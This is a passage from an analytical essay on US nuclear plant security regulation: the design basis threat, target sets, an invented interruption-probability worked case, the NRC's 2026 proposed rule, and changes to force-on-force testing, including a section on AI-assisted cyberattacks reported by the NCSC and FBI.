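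In a smaller change, the agency proposes to abolish the separate channel through which operators must notify it of certain cyber-attacks. No operator has ever used this channel, but the agency says that operators have reported incidents through the general safety and security channels. The lack of notifications is therefore not evidence that nobody has attacked the plants' computers. Officials who revise the DBT would have to pick the cyber cases out of the general reports.

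### AI-assisted attackers in late 2026

AI has recently given human attackers a tool that affects several rows of the DBT at once. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents when he launched the agency's annual report on 3 November 2026. Horne thought the danger was that attackers could now use AI to find and exploit old, neglected flaws on a huge scale, rather than that AI had created new kinds of attack. An NCSC announcement from the same month, *Cyber chief*, predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

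By 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining software designed to test defences with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC stressed that none of the flaws they exploited were new.

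The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes similar campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The attackers' software makes decisions quickly, changes failed requests and tries again, and uses passwords it finds along the way. It helps with every stage from studying the target to stealing data. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, some of them on infrastructure organisations (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

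The warnings do not mention a nuclear plant, and the FBI's account ends with stolen data rather than damaged machinery. Most of these attackers seem to be working at what Li and colleagues call the IT level. Working at that level now takes less effort. Sandia's scale treated people and time as signs of a serious threat, but three extortionists with automated software can now try as many passwords and weak points as a much larger team.

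The rule that a DBT's attributes must form a credible combination is also harder to apply. In the invented country, the militia would once have had to hire the extortionists to get better software tools. Now it might need only a downloaded model and someone to operate it, so combining nine gunmen with a competent cyber-attack no longer requires two groups to cooperate.

Knowledge of the plant remains a barrier, though perhaps a lower one. Attackers still need the operating values and control logic of a particular reactor, and most of that information is not public. But they can steal documents from a supplier or contractor, and an AI model can help them understand thousands of pages that once required a nuclear engineer to interpret. The models are also improving, so an entry for attackers' skill that was reasonable in the summer may already be too low. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major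 step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* urged organisations to reconsider their risks.

### Attackers who work for a government

Stuxnet and Triton raise the question of which attackers the DBT should cover. In the 2026 proposed rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refers to the DBT's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors". In 2007 it had written that the DBT did not focus on the attackers' identity, sponsorship or nationality. The two statements are compatible if the agency draws its evidence from terrorists and criminals but expects plants to resist anyone with the same abilities. But for cyber-attacks, evidence from non-state groups alone would leave out the attackers who have shown the most knowledge of industrial machinery. Benjamin's sample DBT, by contrast, describes a government-backed group.

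The agency also uses the new wording to help justify looser rules for Safeguards Information, which includes plants' security plans. Operators must currently keep this information on computers with no network connection. Under the proposal, staff could view it on networked computers that met federal security standards, and discuss it over commercial encrypted systems without the agency first approving the equipment. The agency says that the present rules are a burden, especially on companies designing new reactors, and that the information is not classified. But foreign intelligence services are among those most likely to steal a security plan, and they could pass it to a group that the DBT does cover.

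It makes sense to leave defence against a foreign government's physical attack to the state, because an army is easy to recognise and only another army can stop it. Neither reason applies to cyber-attacks. FireEye linked the Triton malware to Moscow about a year after investigators found it, but control-room staff would have to respond to an attack within minutes. Government specialists can warn operators beforehand and help them recover, but they cannot block an intruder's access to a pump as soldiers can.

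An operator cannot match a foreign intelligence service's budget, and its computer staff cannot reasonably be expected to stop every attack by one. However, the NRC's main argument for excluding airliners was that private guards may not legally use the weapons needed to shoot them down. No similar law prevents a power company from keeping an analogue backup or a mechanical cut-out on a vital machine, and these work the same way whoever wrote the malicious software.

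## Designing a plant's protection to the specified threat

Once an operator has the DBT, it has to work out which losses would lead to a radioactive release, because a mechanical cut-out on one machine protects the public only if attackers cannot get the same result by wrecking something else. The operator then writes attack scenarios and designs protection that defeats them.

### Finding the target sets

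Engineers find target sets by asking what would have to fail before the fuel overheated, and then what could cause each of those failures. Suppose the invented reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough. Both take their power from one switchboard, which either the grid or a diesel generator can supply. Attackers could stop the cooling in three ways:

- destroy both pumps
- destroy the switchboard
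- cut the grid line and destroy the generator

Each of these is a target set because it contains no unnecessary items. The attackers need to destroy everything in only one set, while the guards have to save at least one item in every set. Saving the switchboard, the generator and one pump would be enough, so the guards don't have to defend the other pump or the grid line, which runs for miles outside the fence. The list also shows that the plant is weakest at the switchboard, since attackers need to destroy nothing else. A second switchboard in another building, able to run both pumps, would force them to destroy two switchboards instead of one.

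Staff actions can belong to a target set too. If a crew could connect a portable pump in time, attackers would also have to stop the crew. The 2026 proposed rule would let an operator count such an action only if there is enough time for it, conditions at the location allow the work, attackers cannot interfere, the equipment is ready, and staff have a written procedure and regular training. The operator could not assume that the guards win, though it could count the time they gain by delaying attackers. The operator would also have to consider cyber-attacks, which might stop both pumps without anyone entering either room.

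Engineers can miss a target set, for instance by overlooking a cable that both pumps share. Outsiders would struggle to notice the omission. When the NRC (2024) proposed separate security rules for advanced reactors, it shared its draft guidance on identifying target sets only with people who had a need to know.

### From the DBT to attack scenarios

A DBT lists what attackers have and can do, and a scenario adds a route and a timetable. The IAEA wants scenarios to cover every credible combination of attributes in the DBT, including blended attacks and collusion with insiders. Each scenario specifies how long the attackers take to get through each barrier and how likely each sensor is to detect them.

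In one scenario for the invented reactor, four of the nine militia members fire on the main gate while the other five land from the river and head for the pumps. Their passive insider has told them when the guards change shifts. The DBT allows them 20 kilograms of commercial explosive, so the engineers work out how long the attackers would need to open the pump-house wall with that charge and a set of power tools.

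Scenario writers should also consider whether different adversaries might cooperate. The invented DBT lists the militia and the extortionists in separate columns. An engineer who considered each column separately would never test an assault in which someone had first disabled the cameras.

### Detection, delay and response

To defeat an attack, the guards have to learn of it, reach the attackers before they finish, and win the fight. Designers express this as

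*P*<sub>E</sub> = *P*<sub>I</sub> × *P*<sub>N</sub>

*P*<sub>E</sub>, the effectiveness of the protection, is the chance that it defeats the attack. *P*<sub>I</sub>, the probability of interruption, is the chance that a sensor detects the attackers while enough delay remains for guards to reach them in time. *P*<sub>N</sub>, the probability of neutralisation, is the chance that guards who arrive in time kill, capture or drive off the attackers.

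An alarm that comes too late cannot contribute to interruption, so the calculation includes only the sensors that still leave the guards enough time:

*P*<sub>I</sub> = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>)

Each *p* is one sensor's chance of detecting the attackers, and the product is the chance that every sensor misses them. The last sensor that counts is the critical detection point. Attackers do best to move stealthily until they pass it and then hurry. A barrier in front of the first sensor doesn't affect the result, because attackers can take as long as they need to cut through an unwatched fence.

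### A worked case

The five attackers from the river must get through a fence, a wall and a door to reach the pumps. All the numbers are invented, and each sensor in this example responds as soon as the attackers reach it.

| Place | Chance of detection | What the attackers do next | Time left before the pumps fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.9 | Cross to the wall (20 s) | 290 s |
| Wall | 0.5 | Break through it (90 s) | 270 s |
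| Door | 0.9 | Break through it (60 s) | 180 s |
| Pumps | No sensor | Destroy them (120 s) | 120 s |

The guards need 200 seconds to respond. An alarm at the fence or the wall gives them enough time, but one at the door comes 20 seconds too late. The chance that the fence and wall sensors both miss is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, so the probability of interruption is 0.95. If the guards have a 0.9 chance of winning, effectiveness is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

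Suppose the officials underestimated the attackers. The engineers allowed 90 seconds for the wall because they expected the explosive only to crack it, leaving the attackers to finish the hole with tools. A better charge might get them through in 15 seconds, and a better cutting tool might halve the time at the door.

| Attackers' ability | Sensors that leave enough time | *P*<sub>I</sub> | *P*<sub>E</sub> |
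|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | Fence and wall | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Door in 30 s | Fence and wall | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Wall in 15 s | Fence | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Wall in 15 s and door in 30 s | None | 0 | 0 |

Breaching the door faster makes no difference on its own, and breaching the wall faster reduces effectiveness by less than five percentage points. If the attackers do both, only 185 seconds remain after the fence alarm, and the guards arrive 15 seconds late. The attackers have cut their time by just over a third with the same number of people and against the same sensors and guards, so a modest error in the ability assumed for them is enough to remove all the protection.

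A small drop in the effectiveness figure can accompany a large loss of margin. If the figure fell from 0.855 to 0.81, a manager might think the plant nearly as safe as before, but the guards' margin after a fence alarm would have shrunk from 90 seconds to 15. Anyone judging a design therefore needs the margins as well as the final figure.

The sudden drop to zero comes partly from treating every time as fixed. Tsvetkov proposes simulating how long attackers and guards take in each scenario. In a simple version, the guards take 175 seconds half the time and 225 seconds the other half, which still averages 200. Effectiveness is then about 0.88 for the original design, 0.45 with the faster wall breach, and 0.41 with faster breaches of both the wall and the door. The decline is more gradual, but the faster wall breach alone now cuts effectiveness by about half.

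The operator can restore the original 0.855, even against the faster attackers, by posting guards close enough to respond in 160 seconds. It could also strengthen the door or detect intruders farther out. But the guards' 0.9 chance of winning also depends on the DBT, which assumes a certain number of attackers with certain weapons. More attackers would reduce that chance, and a group with better tools could easily be larger too.

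The calculation also covers only one route. If effectiveness on another route were 0.6, further work on the river side would do little to stop attackers who knew the site well enough to choose the other route.

### Sensors that fail together

Multiplying the chances of a miss is correct only if the sensors fail independently. Several cameras could fail at once because of fog, a power cut, an insider in the alarm station or an intruder in the computer network that carries the alarms. Five independent sensors, each with a 0.9 chance of detection, would all miss one attack in 100,000. If the attackers also had a 1 in 100 chance of disabling the whole network, about one attack in 100 would go unnoticed, and adding a sixth sensor would barely reduce that rate.

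The Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses part of this problem in the 2026 proposed rule. Every plant with a full security programme would need two staffed alarm stations, and neither station's operator could switch off a sensor without the other's agreement. The rule would also require that no single act within the DBT be able to disable both stations. These are good precautions against a lone insider, but the last one covers only acts within the DBT, so an attacker with better software than officials had assumed might disable the sensors and the backup station together.

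### Dose limits in place of core damage

Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) describes the 253-page proposal as an "omnibus" overhaul. Much of it concerns drug tests, access checks, computer security and exercises. Operators would still have to design physical protection to detect, assess, intercept and neutralise attackers up to the DBT, but the proposal would change what they must prevent, which target sets matter and who may respond.

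It would also replace the phrase "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", the standard in safety regulation. The commissioners decided in October 2016 that the two phrases were functionally equivalent and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. If they were right, the new wording would change nothing by itself. Neither phrase corresponds to a minimum effectiveness, so an operator could not tell from the regulation whether 0.81 was good enough.

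At present, a power reactor's protection must prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent any release that would expose people to more than the two dose limits already used in reactor licensing. Both limits are 25 rem (250 millisieverts), five times what American rules allow a nuclear worker in a year. One applies to a person who spends any two hours at the edge of the site's exclusion area, and the other to a person farther away who stays while the whole radioactive cloud passes.

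The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants an objective that also suits reactors without a conventional core, such as those with liquid fuel. The new objective would cover a release from any source at the plant. Existing reactors could comply by continuing to prevent core damage. But the agency asked commenters whether the change would benefit future plants, since another section already offers new reactors a flexible objective.

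Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, made the main objection. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argued that security forces would no longer have to prevent attacks that released more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), he added that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not count a deliberate meltdown of that severity as radiological sabotage.

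About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment held. The NRC estimated that the highest dose at the site boundary was below 0.1 rem, less than 1/250 of the proposed limit.

An operator would have to show that the dose stayed below the limit even with armed attackers inside the plant, so it could not simply assume that its containment would hold. Dose is harder to check than core damage because engineers would have to calculate how much radioactive material escaped from the fuel, how much of it got out of the building and where the wind took it.

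The change could also remove a safety margin. If protection is designed to prevent core damage and fails because the attackers were stronger than expected, the containment may still limit the release. A plant that already relies on the containment to meet the dose limit does not have that margin.

Lyman's criticism of these limits predates the proposal. His *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language* (2022) called such criteria "crude and archaic" measures of health risk, partly because they ignore the greater harm that radiation does to disadvantaged groups.

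### Achievable target sets

The proposal would also introduce the "achievable target set", which has to meet three conditions:

1. The DBT adversary is able to destroy or disable it.
2. Staff could not prevent an excessive release in the time between the end of the attackers' interference and the release itself.
3. Its loss would irreversibly lead to a dose above the limit.

What an operator had to do would depend on whether its analysis found any.

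| Result of the analysis | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No achievable target set, without counting any action by staff or guards | Exemption from the rest of the main section on physical protection; rules on computers, access and protected information still apply where relevant |
| No achievable target set, but only because staff or guards would act | A security programme that may be limited to making sure they can act |
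| At least one achievable target set | The full programme |

Under the first condition, whether a target set is achievable depends on the adversary defined in the DBT. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new reactor keeps its cooling equipment behind concrete that withstands 20 kilograms of explosive but not 30. If the DBT allows attackers 20 kilograms, the plant may have no achievable target set and no duty to employ armed guards. Nobody there could then stop a group that brought 30 kilograms. The same group would also exceed the DBT at a conventional plant, but that plant would have guards who might still defeat it.

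A mistake in the design basis threat (DBT) does the most harm where officials have relied on it to do without guards. Correcting the mistake would also take time, since an operator cannot quickly thicken a wall or recruit and train a guard force. The proposed paragraph on target sets requires operators to track changes to their equipment, but it does not mention changes to the DBT.

The NRC has a good argument for rewarding strong designs. Companies designed the existing reactors without considering security, and adding it later has been expensive. The proposal would require designers of new plants to consider safety and security together from the start. A thick wall or a buried pump also delays attackers even if no one notices an alarm. A reactor that could not exceed the dose limit, whatever anyone did to it, would pass the test without any assumption about attackers.

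The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supported the flexible framework as a responsible approach to securing them, according to the alliance's Miranda McGuire. Critics doubt that the designs will be as safe as their promoters expect. Lyman (2020) pointed out in *The Risks Of Downsizing Security For New Nuclear Reactors* that the NRC expected advanced reactors to be safer than large conventional ones but did not require it. The 2026 proposal would partly address this by requiring each operator to have an analysis of its own site. For the first plants of a new type, though, that analysis would draw on little operating experience.

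An operator that keeps spent fuel in dry casks, in a store separate from a working reactor, could switch to a simpler set of rules that does not require protection against the DBT. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasons that such a store has no reactor to sabotage and that the casks are robust. The German judges in the Brunsbüttel case wanted a fuller investigation of armour-piercing weapons before accepting a similar conclusion.

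### Ten responders or the police

The proposal would abolish the fixed minimum of ten armed responders. Operators would calculate how many they need to defeat the DBT and record the number in their security plans. Ten may well be too many for a compact plant with strong barriers and too few for a sprawling one. But a fixed minimum protects against a bad calculation. If an operator concluded that six were enough because it assumed attackers would need 90 seconds to breach a wall that actually takes 15, the present rule would still require ten.

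The change would also remove other fixed requirements, including the outdoor lighting level of 0.2 foot-candle and the clear strips beside the perimeter fence. The agency argues that modern sensors detect intruders better than people do in such dim light. The NRC (2026) presented the whole change as a way to let operators adopt newer technology.

Operators could also rely partly or entirely on police or other armed responders from outside, although relying on them entirely would need the Commission's prior approval. An operator that did so would have to:

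- provide enough delay for the outside force to arrive and defeat the attackers
- arrange its layers of response so that no single failure left the plant unable to stop them
- have a substitute ready if the police were unavailable
- give the police information about the site and offer them periodic training

In the worked case, a police unit ten minutes away would need 600 seconds to respond. The fence alarm leaves 290 seconds, so the operator would have to add more than 310 seconds of delay after the alarm. A designer might manage this at a new plant by putting equipment underground, but it would be harder at an old one. The ten minutes must also include assembling officers who can defeat nine attackers with automatic weapons, which may take much longer than getting the first patrol car to the plant.

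The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that local police have other priorities, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. The proposed conditions partly address this by requiring police to take part in performance evaluations, but they would exempt police from the training and qualification standards for plant guards. An operator could offer training to sheriff's deputies but could not make them attend or ensure that they were available during an attack.

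Relying on police also weakens the division of labour between the plant and the state. If police are the first armed force to confront the attackers, the plant has one less force to call on when the attackers turn out to be stronger than the DBT.

### Cost, inspection and timing

Lyman believes the "clear objective" of the proposal is to save reactor owners money. The agency estimates the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings, and nearly all of this would go to the industry. That is roughly $1 million a year for each of the country's fifty-odd nuclear plants. Unless the estimate leaves out the voluntary alternatives, the agency does not seem to expect most existing plants to dismiss their guards. These plants could also keep their present programmes unchanged.

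Saving money is acceptable if the protection remains as good, but somebody has to check that it does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it would review new plants' security plans in advance and verify changes at existing plants through inspection. According to Lyman, it has cut the resources for some routine security inspections by more than half, given some of the work to resident inspectors without specialist training, and closed the office it created after 2001 to oversee security. Inspectors need more expertise when, instead of counting ten responders, they have to judge whether the operator's barrier times are realistic.

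The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the proposal's critics, welcomed its stronger protection against theft of high-assay low-enriched uranium, which would fuel many planned small reactors but could also be useful to bomb-makers.

The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026, and in early December the rule was still a proposal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, gives 12 January 2027 for the final version. That date is plausible because the same timetable gave 4 November for the rule on evidence for reactor licences, and gHale reported that rule as final on 28 October. The security rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and operators would have 180 days from publication to comply.

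## Testing the protection with mock attacks

In the worked case, the guards had a 0.9 chance of winning the fight. Evidence for that figure has to come from making the guards fight, because nobody can work it out from a site plan. In a force-on-force exercise, a trained team acting as the DBT adversary attacks a working plant with weapons that fire blanks and laser beams, and the guards try to stop the attackers.

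A 2005 law requires the NRC to evaluate plants' security at least once every three years and to include mock attacks in these evaluations. The mock attacks must simulate the DBT as closely as practicable, and the NRC must reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

### How an exercise works

In a background paper for its commissioners, the NRC describes an inspection that includes two separate weeks at the plant. In the first week, inspectors tour the site, study the operator's defence plan and talk through possible attacks in tabletop drills. Serving members of the US Special Operations Command help them look for weaknesses. The inspectors then write the attack scenarios, and the mock attackers turn these into detailed plans. The inspectors approve the plans and then give them to the operator.

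The second week currently comes two weeks after the first, and from 2027 the gap will be three weeks. In between, the attackers rehearse, while the operator prepares instructions for the controllers, who act as referees. The operator can also object that a scenario is unrealistic, lacks detail or goes beyond the DBT.

In the exercise, the mock attackers try to reach a target set and pretend to destroy it. Participants wear sensors that register laser hits, while a second squad of guards stays out of the exercise and protects the plant as usual. The teams simulate explosions and breaches. If the controllers allow 90 seconds for breaching a wall because the engineers assumed that time, the exercise cannot reveal whether real attackers would need only 15.

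The plant gets much more warning than real attackers would give it. The operator knows the dates, and some of its staff have read the attack plan. According to the Congressional Research Service, participating guards know that the attack will come within a window of several hours, but they do not know the scenario. The test therefore works only if the people who have read the plan keep it from the guards. This secrecy failed in 2003 at Y-12, a Department of Energy nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. The department's inspector general found that guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a test, which made its results unreliable.

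The nuclear industry manages both teams that play the attackers at power reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute runs one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run the other. The institute's team began as a group of security officers from many plants, who may not attack the plant where they work. NRC inspectors and the military advisers check that the attackers are properly prepared.

Critics questioned the mock attack team's independence from the start. In 2004 the industry chose Wackenhut, a company that guarded many American nuclear plants, to manage the team. The company would look better if its attackers lost to its guards. GAO raised the problem that year and noted that the Department of Energy had accused Wackenhut of cheating in earlier exercises. By 2012 the NRC was reporting that the attackers were credible and well trained.

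### What counts as failure

The NRC has sorted the results into four classes:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of the target set but not all of it |
| Ineffective | The attackers "destroyed" the whole target set |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so much that inspectors could not judge it |

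An exercise can be indeterminate even if the guards win, for example if they beat the attackers with a method that is not in their plan or training. The rule is sensible because the inspectors want to know whether the plan works, and guards who improvise successfully once may not manage it again.

An ineffective exercise has led to a "green" finding, the lowest of four grades, which officially means very low security significance. The label is odd because a real attack of the same kind could have melted the fuel. The response is stricter than the label suggests. The Congressional Research Service reports that the operator usually has to introduce temporary measures, such as extra patrols, before the inspectors leave the area, and keep them until it has a permanent solution.

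### The record since 1991

The NRC has run these exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). It originally inspected each plant once every eight years, then once every three years after the attacks of September 2001.

Lyman reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that guards at 27 of those tested (47 per cent) failed to stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. He adds that the owners had strengthened their security before the tests.

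Recent results are much better. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* provides the figures below for 2024, and its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* provides those for 2025. Each year's figures include one inspection at a fuel factory.

| Year | Exercises | Effective | Marginal | Ineffective | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
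| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. Lyman puts the current failure rate at five to ten per cent of plants a year, but the annual numbers are too small to establish a steady rate. None of the 19 inspections in 2024 included a failure, while two of the 18 in 2025 (11 per cent) may have.

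The old and new figures are not directly comparable, because the 47 per cent is a share of plants and the recent tables count exercises. Still, the improvement is too large to result from the different counting methods, and it came after the NRC strengthened the DBT. Outsiders cannot check whether the scenarios also became easier, because their details are secret.

### What a pass shows

When a plant passes an exercise, its guards have defeated one team that used one plan and stayed within the DBT. Because inspectors choose scenarios that probe weak points, passing is better evidence than defeating a randomly chosen attack. But a plant has had only one or two of these exercises in each recent three-year cycle, and a weak plant can pass by chance.

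In the worked case, effectiveness was 0.855 as designed, but it fell to about 0.45 when the attackers got through the wall faster and the guards' response time varied. If each exercise were an independent trial with those odds, a plant with the higher effectiveness would pass one exercise 86 per cent of the time and two in a row 73 per cent of the time. A plant with the lower effectiveness would pass one 45 per cent of the time and two in a row 20 per cent of the time. One pass is therefore weak evidence about which kind of plant it is, and two passes are noticeably better evidence.

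The combined results for all plants are more informative. In 2024 and 2025 the guards won 64 of 71 exercises, which is good evidence that guards at a typical American plant can usually defeat the mock attackers the NRC sends.

Passing the exercises, however many times, does not show how a plant would fare against attackers stronger than the DBT. A plant that beats nine attackers every time might also beat twelve, or it might fail badly. The exercises are not designed to find out, since the operator can object to any scenario beyond the DBT. They also cannot include a method that none of the inspectors, their advisers or the mock attackers has thought of. Tests of AI systems for dangerous abilities have the same limit.

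### The break-in at Y-12

A plant's protection can also fail against people much weaker than the adversary its DBT describes. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, which stores weapons-grade uranium. Megan Rice, a Catholic nun, was 82, Michael Walli was 63 and Greg Boertje-Obed was 57. They had bolt cutters and hammers but no guns. They reached the outside of the uranium storage building, where they painted slogans, splashed human blood and hammered on the wall.

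The sensors detected the protesters, but the Department of Energy's inspector general found that the site had so many false alarms that guards no longer treated each one as urgent, and that a camera that should have shown the protesters had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the protesters did not promptly take control of them.

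The three protesters had only hand tools, but they reached the most important building on a site designed to stop a far more dangerous group. They did not get inside and had no means of breaking through the walls. The usual design assumption that protection able to stop nine gunmen can also stop three pacifists holds only if the cameras work and somebody acts on the alarms.

A mock attack would probably not have revealed the problem. Guards who expect an attack that evening are unlikely to dismiss an alarm, and an operator has good reason to repair its cameras before the inspectors arrive. Ordinary inspections are more useful here, because an inspector can notice on a normal working day that a camera has been broken for months.

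### The 2026 overhaul

The NRC cut its own exercises from three per inspection to two in 2014 and to one in January 2026. To make up for the latest cut, inspectors would also look more closely at one of the exercises that operators run themselves every year.

The industry wanted to go further. In July 2025, two months after the president ordered the NRC to remove unnecessary burdens, the Nuclear Energy Institute recommended that the agency stop running exercises at operating plants.

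The NRC's staff instead recommended that the commissioners return to two NRC exercises, both in one visit, and stop observing the operator's exercise (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, SECY-26-0015). A single exercise might end quickly, involve only a few of the guards or test only one line of attack. With two, the inspectors would still learn something if a mistake or bad weather spoiled one. Bad weather led to the cancellation of two exercises in 2025. The staff estimated that leaving out the second exercise would save about 32 hours of inspectors' time per inspection.

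King also proposed letting operators write the scenarios. The NRC would choose the target sets, the lines of attack and the attributes from the DBT, and would have to approve each scenario. Inspectors would stop calling exercises effective or ineffective, and losing an exercise would no longer count as a finding in itself. The staff thought the labels encouraged operators to argue about scenarios and to care more about winning than about correcting weaknesses.

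The commissioners accepted the new role for operators and the end of the labels, but kept to one exercise. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the memorandum recording their decision, is dated 2 April, though the NRC gives 3 April as the date of the vote. They also decided that after the current cycle (2026 to 2028), the NRC should only observe a single exercise run by the operator, an option King's paper had not offered them. The staff must produce a plan for the change by June 2028.

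### A limit on the test as well as the threat

Two further changes did not need the commissioners' approval. The staff plan to score each scenario for difficulty and set a maximum, which would restrict how many of the DBT's attributes the attackers could use at once. The industry is developing the scoring method, based on one the Department of Energy uses, and the NRC will evaluate it. The staff also plan to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow unguarded openings in a security boundary. Inspectors would assess those tactics on paper or in other inspections.

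There is a reasonable case for a maximum. A scenario that uses every attribute in the DBT at once may describe an attack that no group would attempt, and so much of it must be simulated that the result means little. The staff say they want scenarios that are challenging but reasonable for a private guard force to defend against. But the NRC already used that standard to decide what went into the DBT. Applying it again means that a plant could pass without facing the full threat it is legally required to defeat.

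Combinations of attacker capabilities matter because their effects do not simply add up. In the worked case, a better explosive charge and a better cutting tool did little separately but together removed all the protection. If a DBT included both but the scoring allowed only one per exercise, the plant could pass every exercise and still lose to an attack within its DBT. King acknowledges that people may think the exercises no longer test the whole DBT. That view would be reasonable with one exercise every three years, because the NRC would need many years to try the important combinations separately.

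### Operators testing themselves

The NRC bases its case for the overhaul on experience and cost. Plants are much better defended than they were in the 1990s, and its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the resources needed for the revised security inspections at about half the previous level. Jeremy Groom, an acting office director at the agency, told Nuclear News that operators know their plants better than the NRC does and could make the scenarios more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target. Operators already write the scenarios for their emergency exercises, in which staff respond to a simulated accident.

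The cut in ordinary inspection hours is smaller than it looks. King compares 287 hours a year per plant under the old programme with 149 to 170 under the staff's proposal, but 287 is the normal figure for the old programme, while the new figures are minimums. The old minimums add up to 216 hours, so comparing minimums gives a cut of 21 to 31 per cent. Resident inspectors, who work at the plant all year, would take over checks on the condition of security equipment. They are well placed to notice a broken camera but would have only limited security training. Computer security inspections will take place every three years instead of every two, although they produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025.

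The argument from experience is weaker for the exercises than for the rest of the programme. The NRC's background paper says the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not readily find in security plans, even at plants that have been through several. Observers have noticed, for instance, that guards needed to move and identify targets differently to avoid shooting each other. Past success also results partly from the tests, since operators knew that an outside team was coming.

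Operators' knowledge of their plants also has a drawback, because the people who know where the defence is weakest work for the company that would have to pay to fix it. Unlike an emergency exercise, a mock attack has an opponent, and it is only as hard as that opponent makes it.

The idea that plants should test their own security predates the present programme. The NRC cancelled its exercises in the summer of 1998 under pressure from the industry, then restored them after staff members' objections reached the press. According to Lyman, the industry next proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched, and the agency was about to agree when the attacks of September 2001 changed the politics. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's exercises, had called the proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

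Lyman considers the 2026 decision legally dubious. The 2005 law requires the Commission to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises, and the NRC could argue that watching an exercise counts as evaluating it. The duty to reduce conflicts of interest is harder to satisfy. The NRC's background paper lists three safeguards: an independent attacking team, standard laser equipment supplied by the agency, and scenarios written by the inspectors. It states that none of them applies when the NRC observes an operator's own exercise. The commissioners told the staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the attackers and the equipment but did not say what would replace them.

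The staff's proposal would have kept outside attackers and standard equipment while giving operators a larger part in the planning. It seems the better choice, since it dealt with most of the industry's complaints and required only a modest amount of inspectors' time. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declined significantly, but a decline will be harder to notice without the labels. King says the annual report to Congress will need a new format because the NRC will no longer formally decide how each exercise ended, so the public count of ineffective exercises will stop.

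The 2026 proposed rule would also require fewer drills, so guards would get less practice. At present, guards who help defend the plant must take part in a tactical drill every quarter and a force-on-force exercise every year. Drills take guards away from other work or require overtime, and repeating a familiar one may teach them little. But after 2028 the operators' own drills and exercises will be the only live tests of most plants' defences, and the NRC plans to watch just one exercise at each plant every three years.

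## Revising the threat when capabilities change

A plant's guards can defeat every mock attack and still be unprepared if real attackers have improved since officials wrote the DBT. The IAEA suggests that states review the threat assessment and the DBT every 12 to 18 months, repeating the whole assessment each time. If nothing important has changed, officials can leave the DBT unchanged.

Some developments should lead to an earlier review:

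- an attack or other event anywhere in the world, nuclear or not, that significantly changes the threat
- a change in law or policy that alters who is responsible for protection
- a change at a facility that could make an attack more harmful, such as a new type of reactor or more highly enriched fuel
- a request from an authority, a technical support organisation or an operator

An operator that hears informally of a new method of attack should tell the regulator, so that officials can judge how credible and urgent the information is.

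American officials reviewed the threat every six months when GAO examined the process in 2006. A more recent NRC page, *Threat Assessment*, describes a yearly review. Staff must immediately tell the commissioners anything they learn that casts doubt on the DBT, and an on-call team can send warnings to plants between reviews.

From the late 1970s to 2006, the NRC changed the DBT only twice in response to a change in the threat. It added truck bombs after the incidents of 1993 and strengthened the whole DBT in 2003. Both changes followed terrorist attacks in the United States, so frequent reviews do not guarantee that officials will act on a danger before someone demonstrates it.

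### Alert levels between reviews

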